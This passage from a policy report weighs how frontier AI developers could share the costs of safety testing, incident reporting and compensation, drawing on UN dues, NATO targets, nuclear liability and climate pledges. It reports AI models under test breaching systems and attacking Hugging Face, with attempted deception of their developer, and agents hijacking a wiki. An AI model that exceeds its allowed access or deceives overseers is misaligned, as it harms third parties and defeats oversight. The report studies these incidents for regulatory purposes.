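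The Shapley value has an advantage here because calculating it does not require revenue figures, only the cost of each part of the test and a list of which developers need each part. That list could reveal that a rival's unreleased model is unusually capable, so the accountant should keep it private too.

### Who writes the test?

Critics suspect that the large companies want an antitrust exemption for reasons beyond safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. That dispute is mainly about a coordinated slowdown, but a shared safety test could have the same effect.

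Suppose A and B write a test that requires a 24-hour monitoring team. They already have one, while D would have to hire ten people. Customers then begin to demand that developers pass the test, and D loses business even if its model is safe. A and B may have meant no harm, since engineers naturally design tests around the systems they know.

Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Guidance would be easier to correct than a statute, though it would not stop private lawsuits.

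ARI proposes that developers contribute their expertise while the government sets the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups also asked for mandatory, independent audits. Government control would make it harder for A and B to write rules for their own benefit, but officials would still depend on them for much of the technical knowledge. Small developers and outside experts should therefore help write the test too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the large developers already share safety information, would be a poor choice to write it alone because none of its members are start-ups.

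A pool should also separate votes from payments. Under the Shapley value, A and B pay $16 million of the $20 million. If votes were proportional to payments, A and B would have 80% of the votes and D would have 5%. Giving each developer one vote would prevent A and B from outvoting the others. Letting D use a cheaper test if an outside assessor finds it equally good would protect D even when it loses the vote.

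## Dividing incident reporting and response

Even good tests miss some dangers, and sometimes the testing itself goes wrong. Dealing with an incident involves four tasks, and the party responsible for a task is not always the one able to do it.

| Task | Who is able to do it | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The company running the model, from its records; the victim, from the damage | Large developers, under their own safety frameworks |
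| Reporting | Anyone who knows about the incident | The developer |
| Containing | The company running the model, by stopping it; the victim, by securing its own systems | Large developers, under their frameworks; the FRONTIER Act would also let the state order a stop |
| Paying for the harm | The developer, the company running the model, or their insurers | The victim, unless it can make someone else pay |

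The company running a model may not be its developer. A hospital, for example, might run a downloaded model on its own computers, where only the hospital has the records and can shut the model down. The American laws still require the developer to report an incident, although it may never hear of it. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, partly addresses this problem. Developers that sign it must make it easy for customers and other outsiders to report incidents. They must also look for problems with their models in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases.

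### What developers must report, and how fast

The theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model show how much the rules differ. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run the model.

| Rules | Stolen weights | Loss of control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
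| New York, RAISE Act | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Always | Always | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| EU code | Always | Only if it leads to a listed harm | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

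The American schemes also cover catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

Europe's deadlines are mostly longer than New York's, but its reports take more work. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The first report under the EU code must also explain the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident that took six months to resolve could require eight documents in Europe and one in New York.

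The penalties differ even more. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $60 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.8 billion.

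The definition of an incident can change a developer's workload more than the deadline does. Suppose that in one year a developer loses control of a model seven times, with one of those incidents injuring someone, and a thief copies the weights of another model without hurting anyone. If none of these cases involved deception, the developer would owe New York one report. Under the FRONTIER Act it would owe eight. At $50,000 of staff time per report, the cost would rise from $50,000 to $400,000. The extra $350,000 would matter little to a large company, but it would be 3.5% of revenue for the start-up that earns $10 million a year. The government would also have eight reports to review instead of one.

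The broader definition is still better because the seven extra reports could warn officials before anyone gets hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a law covering only mass harm gives a government little information it would not get anyway. They would require a report whenever an incident is likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. That test is hard for a company to apply during an emergency, so they would let a regulator write more specific rules and update them.

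### The July 2026 case

In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. OpenAI had records of its models' activity but did not know that they had attacked anyone. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later OpenAI technical report.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff investigate an alert and decide that the test can continue |
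| 5 July | | Staff find a serious breach of an internal system by models under test |
| 7 July | | Restarts its hacking tests after making some fixes |
| 11–13 July | Suffers the attack | Does not know about it |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack publicly, having also told law enforcement | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Investigates a new alert about its own systems |
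| 20 July | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches | Finds Hugging Face passwords or keys among its models' files and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Discloses its models' role publicly |

The victim therefore reported first, and the developer followed five days later. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the technical report shows that the team also needed Hugging Face's help to make the connection. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

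A shorter deadline for reporting the attack would have made no difference, because the deadline runs only from when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI had reason to believe this on 20 July and disclosed the attack publicly the next day. The delay was in noticing the attack, and OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A broader definition might have helped. If the breach that staff found on 5 July counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Officials could then have asked whether it was safe to continue the tests. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI might have argued that a breach inside its own network did not qualify.

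The government could also match reports from victims with reports from developers. But under New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, officials only "may" review reports from the public, so they could have left a report from Hugging Face unread even though it came first. Requiring officials to read any report from a company that has suffered an attack would improve these rules and add little work.

Hugging Face, the victim, also did most of the work of containing the attack. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and brought in outside specialists. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions for security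 work. Developers could arrange such access in advance for companies likely to be attacked, which would be a small burden.

### Did anyone have to report it?

Arnold and Llerena explain why California officials could plausibly decide that the attack fell below the state's threshold. Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer, that this happened outside a test designed to elicit deception, and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, they doubted that the attack met all three conditions. OpenAI's later report describes attempts at deception, which strengthens the case that the first condition was met, but the third is still in dispute.

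The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill written around the same time, would not have required a report of the attack either. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires reports of loss of control only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack happened during a test, yet the bill's sponsors cited it as a reason for the bill.

Lawyers in Europe disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the law. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office anyway. An exemption for tests makes sense when a failed test hurts nobody, but much less sense once a test has damaged another company.

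### Why companies report too little

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report after such incidents. Companies have good reasons to report less than the public would like. A report can help every other developer fix the same weakness, but only the company that files it faces the bad publicity, and it may also face legal trouble. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, describes a wave of lawsuits and investigations since July. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

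If a report would save each of five rivals $1 million but cost the reporter $3 million in lawsuits and lost sales, the industry as a whole would gain $2 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would not be enough to make the company report, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum might be enough, because for a company that could owe $1.8 billion, a 1% chance of the full fine is an expected cost of $18 million.

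The same incentive discourages companies from looking for incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs. On 30 July it reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. If it had not searched, it might have had nothing to report. A law that punishes only late reporting rewards developers for monitoring poorly, so it also needs to set a minimum standard for monitoring.

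These disclosures show that companies sometimes report without a clear legal duty. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent in July, since Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to it. Anthropic's search is better evidence of goodwill, though it came when the industry was under scrutiny.

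Reports can also arrive late. OpenAI filed an EU report about a spring incident in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a European Commission spokesperson would not reveal when the report arrived. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", so people can dispute whether a report is late unless the developer has accepted the code's fixed deadlines.

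### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding some weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Partly in response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, may not use the reports as evidence unless they concern an accident or a crime.

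The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it normally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. This protection gives pilots a reason to report. The system has collected more than two million reports.

AI incident reports have only part of this protection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the text on CounselStack, and New York has a similar exemption. But New York's office must consider passing reports to the state attorney general, who can sue for fines. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, also lets state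 attorneys general receive reports and sue developers that break its reporting rules.

Under a protected system for AI, developers could report near misses to a body without enforcement powers. If this protection cut the cost of reporting in the earlier example from $3 million to $100,000, New York's $1 million fine would make reporting worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery was above 10%. Combining protection with fines would therefore work better than using either alone.

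Reports would be harder to keep anonymous than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals could often guess which one had filed a report. The body could combine several reports before publishing, but that would delay urgent warnings.

The protection should also exclude incidents that harm outsiders, just as the aviation rules exclude accidents. OpenAI would then have had protection for reporting the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but not for the attack on Hugging Face. That seems right, since the early reports are the ones that might prevent an attack.

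### How nuclear operators pay for accidents

Reporting an incident does not compensate the victim. Fines go to the government, and the RAISE Act states that it gives victims no new right to sue. A victim would have to sue under ordinary law, for example by showing that the developer was negligent, and a small developer might not be able to pay.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies would not build reactors because insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and guaranteed some compensation for victims. Congress extended it in 2024 for another 40 years.

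The money now comes in two layers. The operator of a large reactor must have $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally per reactor, whoever caused the accident. Each reactor's share is limited to about $158 million per accident, before a possible 5% surcharge, and its operator pays at most about $25 million of that a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set these two limits in 2023 and adjusts them for inflation every five years. With about 95 reactors, the second layer could provide roughly $15 billion.

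Operators pay into the second layer only after a large accident, and they have never had to do so. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American nuclear power plant, cost insurers about $71 million. If damages exceed both layers, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims. The operator's coverage also pays when a supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to identify the supplier.

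### A small version for AI

The four developers that shared the regulator's bill together earn $100 billion a year. If each must have $500 million of insurance and D's model causes $3 billion of damage, D's insurer pays the first $500 million and the pool must cover the other $2.5 billion. The payments below are in millions of dollars.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in use | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
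| Payment, equal per model | 1,250 | 750 | 250 | 250 |
| Payment, by revenue | 1,500 | 750 | 225 | 25 |

The first rule copies the nuclear system. D's payment is a quarter of its annual revenue, and paying it all at once could bankrupt D. With a limit of $50 million per model per year, D would have five years to pay. Victims need the money sooner, so the pool would have to borrow it or the government would have to advance it.

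Suppose also that no developer can owe more than $300 million per model. The pool could then raise $3 billion from the ten models, and D's insurance would bring the total to $3.5 billion. If the damage were $10 billion, the other $6.5 billion would not be covered by the pool or the insurance. The limit makes the developers' costs predictable by moving the largest losses onto victims or taxpayers.

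A would pay five times as much as D for an accident that D caused, which gives A a reason to watch D. Nuclear operators watch one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after Three Mile Island to inspect their plants. AI developers could do the same, though they would have to avoid exposing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. But D has less reason to be careful when others pay most of the cost. The pool could reduce this problem by recovering more from a developer that ignored its own safety framework.

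### How far the nuclear system fits AI

Models are much harder for a regulator to count than reactors, which are large, licensed buildings. A developer might sell one model in six versions, or replace five models with one that does the same work. Under the per-model rule, A could cut its payment from $1.25 billion to about $417 million by merging its five models into one. Revenue would be a better basis, as it is for the regulator's budget.

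Reactor accidents also happen in a known place, whereas the source of an AI attack can be hard to trace. Hugging Face had full records of the attack on its systems but could not tell whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Tracing the source would be harder if a criminal had downloaded a model, trained it further and run it on rented computers. The original developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm, a defence the RAISE Act expressly allows. Nuclear law avoids many of these disputes by requiring payment from the operator's cover, but that works only if someone can identify the operator.

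The size of the damage may be harder to predict too. A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which gives experts some basis for estimating the worst case. But a model can run in thousands of places at once, and a pathogen that someone made with its help could spread around the world. Even a nuclear accident can cost several times what the American pool would provide. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including compensation, clean-up and decommissioning, at more than 20 trillion yen.

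The pool also depends on the other members staying in business. If a disaster led governments to shut down every frontier model, developers would lose the revenue they were supposed to pay from. Nuclear pools also face this danger, since Japan temporarily closed all its reactors after Fukushima. AI developers may be more exposed because several models could share the same flaw.

A compensation pool would work best for traceable accidents with limited costs, such as an attack that begins in a developer's own tests. It could pay the victim quickly and settle the developers' shares afterwards. The government could run a separate fund for harm with no identifiable source and charge all large developers in proportion to their revenue. Neither fund could promise full compensation for a global catastrophe.

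## Formulas that states use for dues, defence spending and climate targets

Governments have divided shared obligations in several ways for decades. The United Nations calculates its members' dues with a formula. NATO sets a fraction of national income that every member should spend on its own defence. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each state chooses its own target and explains why that target is fair.

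### UN dues

The UN's regular budget was $3.45 billion in 2026. Every three years, members approve a new scale of assessments, which sets the share each member pays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The UN's *Committee on Contributions* lists the elements of the current scale, which runs from 2025 to 2027.

The UN bases each member's dues mainly on gross national income, the total that a country's people and companies earn in a year. It averages this income over several years, then reduces the figure for countries with heavy foreign debts or low income per person.

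| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with average national income | $100 billion |
| Subtract an eighth of the foreign debt, or $5 billion | $95 billion |
| Compare income per person, now $5,000, with the world average (say $12,500) | 60% below average |
| Apply a discount of 80% of that gap, or 48% | $49.4 billion |
| Divide by world income (say $100 trillion) | 0.049% |

The country would owe about $1.7 million, roughly half what it would owe without the two reductions. Countries with above-average incomes cover the low-income discount. The UN does the calculation twice, once with three-year averages and once with six-year averages, and takes the mean of the two results.

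The scale also limits how little or how much a member can pay. Every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget, or about $34,500. The least developed countries pay at most 0.01%, and nobody pays more than 22%. Only the United States reaches the 22% ceiling, while China pays 20% and Japan 6.9%. The United States earns roughly a quarter of the world's income, and a 25% share would cost it about $100 million more a year, which the other members pay instead.

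Many UN members pay late even though a precise formula sets their dues. By 13 July 2026, only 120 of the 193 members had paid the year's dues in full, and 65 of those payments came at least 30 days after the February deadline, according to JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026). The cash shortage became so serious that the General Assembly revised its financial rules in June to ease it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*.

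The United States owes the UN more than any other member does. At the end of September it owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget, about 1.7 times its annual dues, and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, which has a separate budget and scale. Part of the peacekeeping debt arose because Congress capped the American contribution at 25% in 1994, in effect replacing the UN's figure with a share it set itself. The UN now sets the American share at 26.15%, and on a budget of $5.4 billion the difference adds about $62 million to the debt each year.

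The main penalty for not paying UN dues is weak. According to the Congressional Research Service, members may lose their vote in the General Assembly once they owe as much as their contributions for the previous two years. A member can stay almost two years behind indefinitely without losing its vote. Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget, enough to keep its vote at the session starting the following week.

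A US official had said that any payment would depend on UN reforms, so the dispute is partly about how the UN behaves. But members at both ends of the scale also complain about the formula. Schaefer (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the smallest payers owe less than $40,000 and have the same vote as the United States, which owes more than 184 other members combined. Iraq's representative, speaking for a group of developing countries at a United Nations meeting, had already countered this kind of complaint by saying that the member with more than half of the unpaid dues was also the only one to benefit from the ceiling. If a testing pool gave each AI developer one vote, its largest payer could make similar complaints.

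The UN's discount for poorer countries would work well in a fee for AI developers because it shrinks gradually, without a jump at a threshold. Suppose New York replaced its exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue with this discount. A developer with $200 million in revenue is 60% below the threshold, so it would get 48% off and pay as if it earned $104 million. If the industry earned $100 billion and the regulator cost $20 million, that developer would pay about $21,000. A developer with $490 million would get only 1.6% off, so crossing $500 million would hardly change its bill. However, the regulator would have to collect small sums from companies that now pay nothing.

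### NATO's spending target

NATO has a small common budget, but its members pay for most of its military strength by funding their own armed forces. Its best-known spending target is a fraction of each member's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year. The target doesn't set a total for the alliance, so it doesn't determine who should make up the difference if one member spends too little.

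According to NATO, its defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence, and heads of government adopted it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Only three members met it that year. By early 2024, NATO expected 18 to do so, according to Shephard Media's *European NATO countries reach average defence spending requirement and renew Ukrainian support*. The Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025) shows that all members now exceed it.

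It is hard to say how much of the rise in defence spending was due to NATO's target. Most members missed it for years, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave them a much stronger reason to spend. American presidents also pressed them to spend more. The target probably helped by making it obvious which members were behind.

In 2025 NATO members raised their defence spending target to 5% of GDP by 2035. *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) divides this into at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. Members submit annual plans for reaching the target, and the alliance will review the balance of spending in 2029.

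Each defence ministry reports its own spending in the core category under an agreed definition (NATO, 2025), which excludes civil defence and payments for war damage. Even so, the figures are not fully comparable. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Bang for the Buck?* (2026) finds that they depend on how a country organises its public sector. For example, one army might run its own hospitals, while another sends its soldiers to civilian hospitals funded by the health ministry.

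The 1.5% category is much looser. Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* (2025) reports that NATO's four-page definition is still vague. In 2025 Italian ministers suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count because the army could use it. The defence researcher Perot (2025) expects the new targets to cause friction because their scope is partly unclear, members dispute whether they are binding, and enforcement will be soft.

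NATO members are reaching the looser target first. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) forecasts that 17 of them will meet the 1.5% target in 2026, nine years early, but only five will meet the 3.5% target. The 1.5% target is easier to meet because it is smaller, but a country can also meet it by counting existing spending that fits the description. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a country has done this, because NATO's official spending figures leave out this category of spending, as the think tank ICDS (2026) notes.

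Spain refused to commit to 5% of GDP. Its prime minister argued that the country could provide all the forces NATO had asked of it for about 2.1%. President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Spain in response, although Janes points out that the European Union negotiates tariffs for all its members together. Spain had a reasonable point in principle, since a country whose army does the same job for less money is not a worse ally. But anyone can check a budget now, whereas no one can tell whether 2.1% is enough until the forces exist.

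### A fixed fraction for AI safety

Some researchers want a similar target for AI developers. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others wrote in the journal Science that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Hinton has also suggested devoting a third of computing power to safety, and in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its own.

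A safety target based on money has different effects from one based on computing power. Suppose a developer's research budget is $3 billion, with $2.4 billion for computing and $600 million for staff. A third of the budget is $1 billion, which the developer can spend on whatever its safety researchers need most. A third of the computing power is worth $800 million, but the developer could meet that target without hiring anyone new to use it.

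Either target would be a large change. In the starting scenario of Gan's model, a laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety and 50% for capability research. To bring safety to a third of the two combined, it would have to more than triple the computing power it uses for safety. A small developer might struggle to pay for either target. The start-up that spends $100 million a year on AI and earns $10 million would owe about $33 million if all its spending counted as research.

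A developer could avoid most of this by defining "safety" broadly. Suppose the developer with the $3 billion budget already spends $150 million on research into catastrophic risks. By counting other existing work as safety, it could reach $1 billion without doing anything new.

| What the developer counts as safety | Cost | Why it would pay for this anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Research on catastrophic risks | $150 million | Partly out of concern, partly for its reputation |
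| Training models to follow instructions | $300 million | Customers want obedient models |
| Securing the company's network | $250 million | Rivals could steal its trade secrets |
| Filtering offensive answers | $200 million | Offensive answers drive customers away |
| Reducing factual errors | $100 million | Accurate models sell better |
| Total | $1 billion | |

These labels are not false, since network security does keep thieves away from dangerous models, just as soldiers could drive over the Italian bridge. But the public would gain nothing from the spending target, and the developer could advertise that it spends a third of its budget on safety.

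If only the first row counted, the developer would be at 5% and would need to spend another $850 million on work in that row. But a strict list might leave out a useful new kind of research, and a developer under pressure to meet the target could cut network security to pay for work on the list. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a lower target for catastrophic-risk research, perhaps 10%, and a separate minimum standard for security. Developers could still report their other safety spending, but it would not count towards the 10%.

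The developer could also reduce the budget that the fraction applies to. If it reclassified $1 billion of its research as "product development", a third of the remaining $2 billion would be about $667 million. The regulator would therefore have to define research as carefully as safety.

NATO counts military aid to Ukraine towards a member's own spending target, so giving aid does not make the target harder to meet. This rule is worth copying for AI developers, who could get credit for money they give to a shared test suite or staff they lend to the victim of an attack.

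Spain's objection applies here too, because a spending fraction measures effort, and a laboratory can spend $1 billion on poor research. But NATO can tell a member how many brigades it needs, whereas nobody can yet specify how much safety research a frontier model needs. A spending target is therefore more defensible for AI than for defence, provided that developers also have to pass tests.

### A climate formula, worked through

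Climate formulas divide a common effort, as UN dues do, but states have never agreed on one. Many of the proposals combine responsibility for past emissions with ability to pay:

share = w × share of past emissions + (1 − w) × share of ability to pay

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three countries must together cut 100 million tonnes of emissions a year, and w is 0.5.

| | North | East | South |
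|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past emissions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of ability to pay | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Share of the effort | 52.5% | 32.5% | 15% |

North would have to cut 52.5 million tonnes, East 32.5 million and South 15 million.

The inputs are as open to dispute as the weight. Countries that industrialised early have a larger share of past emissions if the count starts in 1850 than if it starts in 1990. Ability to pay could mean all income, or only income above what people need to live on. In a country where half the people earn $2,000 a year and the other half earn $30,000, the average income is $16,000. If only income above $10,000 counts, the average counted income is $10,000, because the poorer half adds nothing. In a country where everyone earns $16,000, it is only $6,000.

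### Targets that states set for themselves

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not prescribe a formula for states' climate targets. States submit their own targets every five years and explain why they consider them "fair and ambitious", as Climate Strategies describes. They also review their collective progress every five years.

In the example, North would base its target on ability to pay and offer 45 million tonnes. East and South would base theirs on past emissions and offer 30 million and 10 million. The offers total 85 million tonnes, which leaves a shortfall of 15 million even though each country has correctly applied a respectable principle.

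Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen (2018), in *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges*, did this calculation for real countries. They took five formulas for sharing the effort of keeping warming well below 2°C and gave each country whichever demanded least of it. The resulting emissions for 2030 matched the total under countries' actual pledges. If countries continued in this way, the median estimate of warming by 2100 was 2.3°C. This shows that a group can miss its goal by a wide margin even if every member uses a defensible formula. The match does not prove that governments chose their targets by looking for the least demanding formula, since some pledged more than that formula required and others pledged less.

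They also proposed making the common goal stricter while letting each country keep its preferred formula. If every country aimed for 1.3°C in its own way, together they would keep warming well below 2°C. The same correction would work for New York's regulator. When each of the four developers paid under the rule it preferred, the office collected $12 million of the $20 million it needed. If the office announced a budget of $33.3 million instead, the same choices would bring in $20 million. But the office would have to announce a budget it did not intend to spend, and the correction would work only until a developer thought of a formula under which it owed even less.

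Håkon Sælen and Vegard Tørstad, writing for Climate Strategies, report that in the three years before the Paris Agreement, Australia, Canada, Russia and the United States appealed to capability in more than three quarters of their references to fairness. Capability is the idea that everyone able to cut emissions should do so. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia mostly appealed to responsibility for past emissions. Rich countries may have favoured capability, even though it applies to them too, because it also covers rising economies such as China, which had no individual duty to cut emissions under the earlier Kyoto Protocol.

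Sælen and Tørstad compared more than 160 parties to the climate talks and found that the principle a party favoured was best predicted by whether the UN's 1992 climate treaty had classed it as a developed country, rather than by its past emissions or wealth. That classification had decided who owed cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, so states may have been defending their legal category as much as their economic interests. AI laws also create categories, and a developer that is exempt from audits may come to regard its exemption as a matter of fairness. A legislature that later wants to move the threshold should expect that argument.

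### Can outsiders judge the targets?

Independent researchers could assess what each state owes, to avoid relying on states' flattering views of themselves, but researchers also have to choose a formula. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, a group led by Kate Dooley of the University of Melbourne reviewed 16 studies of fair shares under the Paris Agreement and found that ten were presented as neutral but used a narrow set of ethical views that tended to favour wealthier countries.

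One source of this bias is grandfathering, which treats a country's current emissions as a reason to let it keep emitting. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and one emits 20 tonnes per person while the other emits 2. If both cut by half, they emit 10 tonnes and 1 tonne per person. Equal allowances with the same total would be 5.5 tonnes each. A researcher who wants to appear impartial might average the two methods and get 7.75 and 3.25, which still gives the high emitter more than twice the allowance of the other country.

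Researchers can also introduce bias by leaving results out. The Climate Action Tracker, a widely used rating of national targets, drops some studies as statistical outliers, and Dooley's group says this removes whole categories of ethical views. An unusual result may be a mistake, but it may also come from a principle that few researchers share.

Dooley and her colleagues have ethical views of their own, and someone who accepts grandfathering would classify the 16 studies differently. They admit that no such study can be value-neutral and want researchers to state their assumptions, which is also good advice for anyone who assesses AI developers. An assessor that asked every developer to raise its safety spending by 50% would be grandfathering too. A company that spends $100 million would have to add $50 million, while an equally large rival that had neglected safety and spent $10 million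 would add only $5 million.

### How developers differ from states

States rarely disappear, but AI developers can go bankrupt, merge or stop training frontier models. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over its UN seat, and researchers could still assign past Soviet emissions to the new states by territory. A bankrupt developer may have no successor. A law could make whoever buys a developer or its models take on its share of the testing and reporting duties, but someone else would have to take them on if there is no buyer.

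Developers also grow far faster than countries. Suppose a developer had revenue of $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion in the last three years and nothing before that. The UN's method takes the mean of the three-year and six-year averages, which is $3.5 billion, so the developer would pay less than half as much as a rival with a steady $8 billion a year. The scale would then stay fixed for three years. If the developer's revenue kept doubling, it would reach $64 billion in the third year, and the developer would still pay as if it earned $3.5 billion. An AI regulator should therefore base bills on the latest year and correct them when the final accounts arrive. A NATO-style fraction needs less adjustment, since the required sum grows with the research budget.

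States disagree about how far back to count emissions when setting climate targets. The equivalent choice matters much less for AI because training compute grows so fast. If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, the latest year accounts for about three quarters of all the compute it has ever used. A formula based on past compute would therefore give nearly the same result whether it started counting in 2018 or 2023.

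Secrecy is a greater obstacle. The UN General Assembly requires its committee to use "reliable, verifiable and comparable" data, and countries publish their national income. Other governments and journalists could argue about Italy's bridge because Italian ministers discussed it in public. If a developer counted a sales project as safety research in a private budget, its rivals and the public might never find out. An auditor with access to the accounts would have to check, and the regulator would have to publish enough of the results to show how the auditor applied the definition.

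A government can compel a company, and this is the difference most favourable to AI regulation. No one can force a state to pay its UN dues or cut its emissions, and a state can leave. In January 2026 President Trump told US agencies to stop taking part in the UN's climate treaty, along with dozens of other international bodies. New York can apply its formula without a developer's consent and shut out any developer that does not pay. States accepted setting their own targets because no government could impose targets on them, so a legislature has little reason to offer developers the same freedom.

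That power applies only within the state's borders, so a Chinese developer that offers no models in New York owes the state nothing, however much risk its models create there. To charge developers everywhere, governments would first have to agree on a formula, and each could again argue for the one that charges its own companies least.

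## Why self-assessed shares come out too low

A self-assessed share is the share of a common cost that a developer says it owes. If the four developers that shared the New York regulator's bill, A to D, could each choose the rule that was cheapest for them (equal division, revenue, training compute or AI spending), they would cover only 60% of the bill. A and B would choose equal division and offer 25% each, while C and D would choose revenue and offer 9% and 1%.

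### The cheapest shares never cover the cost

The same thing happens with any set of rules that give different answers. Let m_i be the smallest share that developer i has under any of the rules. Now pick one rule, such as revenue, and call developer i's share under it r_i. The smallest share can't be larger than the revenue share, so m_i ≤ r_i for every developer. Adding up all the developers gives

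m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n ≤ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n = 1

The offers therefore never add up to more than 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if one rule gives every developer its lowest share. In that case all the rules must give the same shares, because each rule covers the full cost and can charge one developer more only by charging another less.

When there are only two rules, the size of the shortfall has a simple formula:

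shortfall = ½ × (sum of the differences between each developer's two shares)

The developers in the example chose only two rules, equal division and revenue. The shares under these rules differ by 35 percentage points for A, 5 for B, 16 for C and 24 for D. These differences add up to 80 points, and the shortfall is half of that, or 40 points. When developers can choose between two respectable rules, the shortfall grows with the difference between the shares the rules assign.

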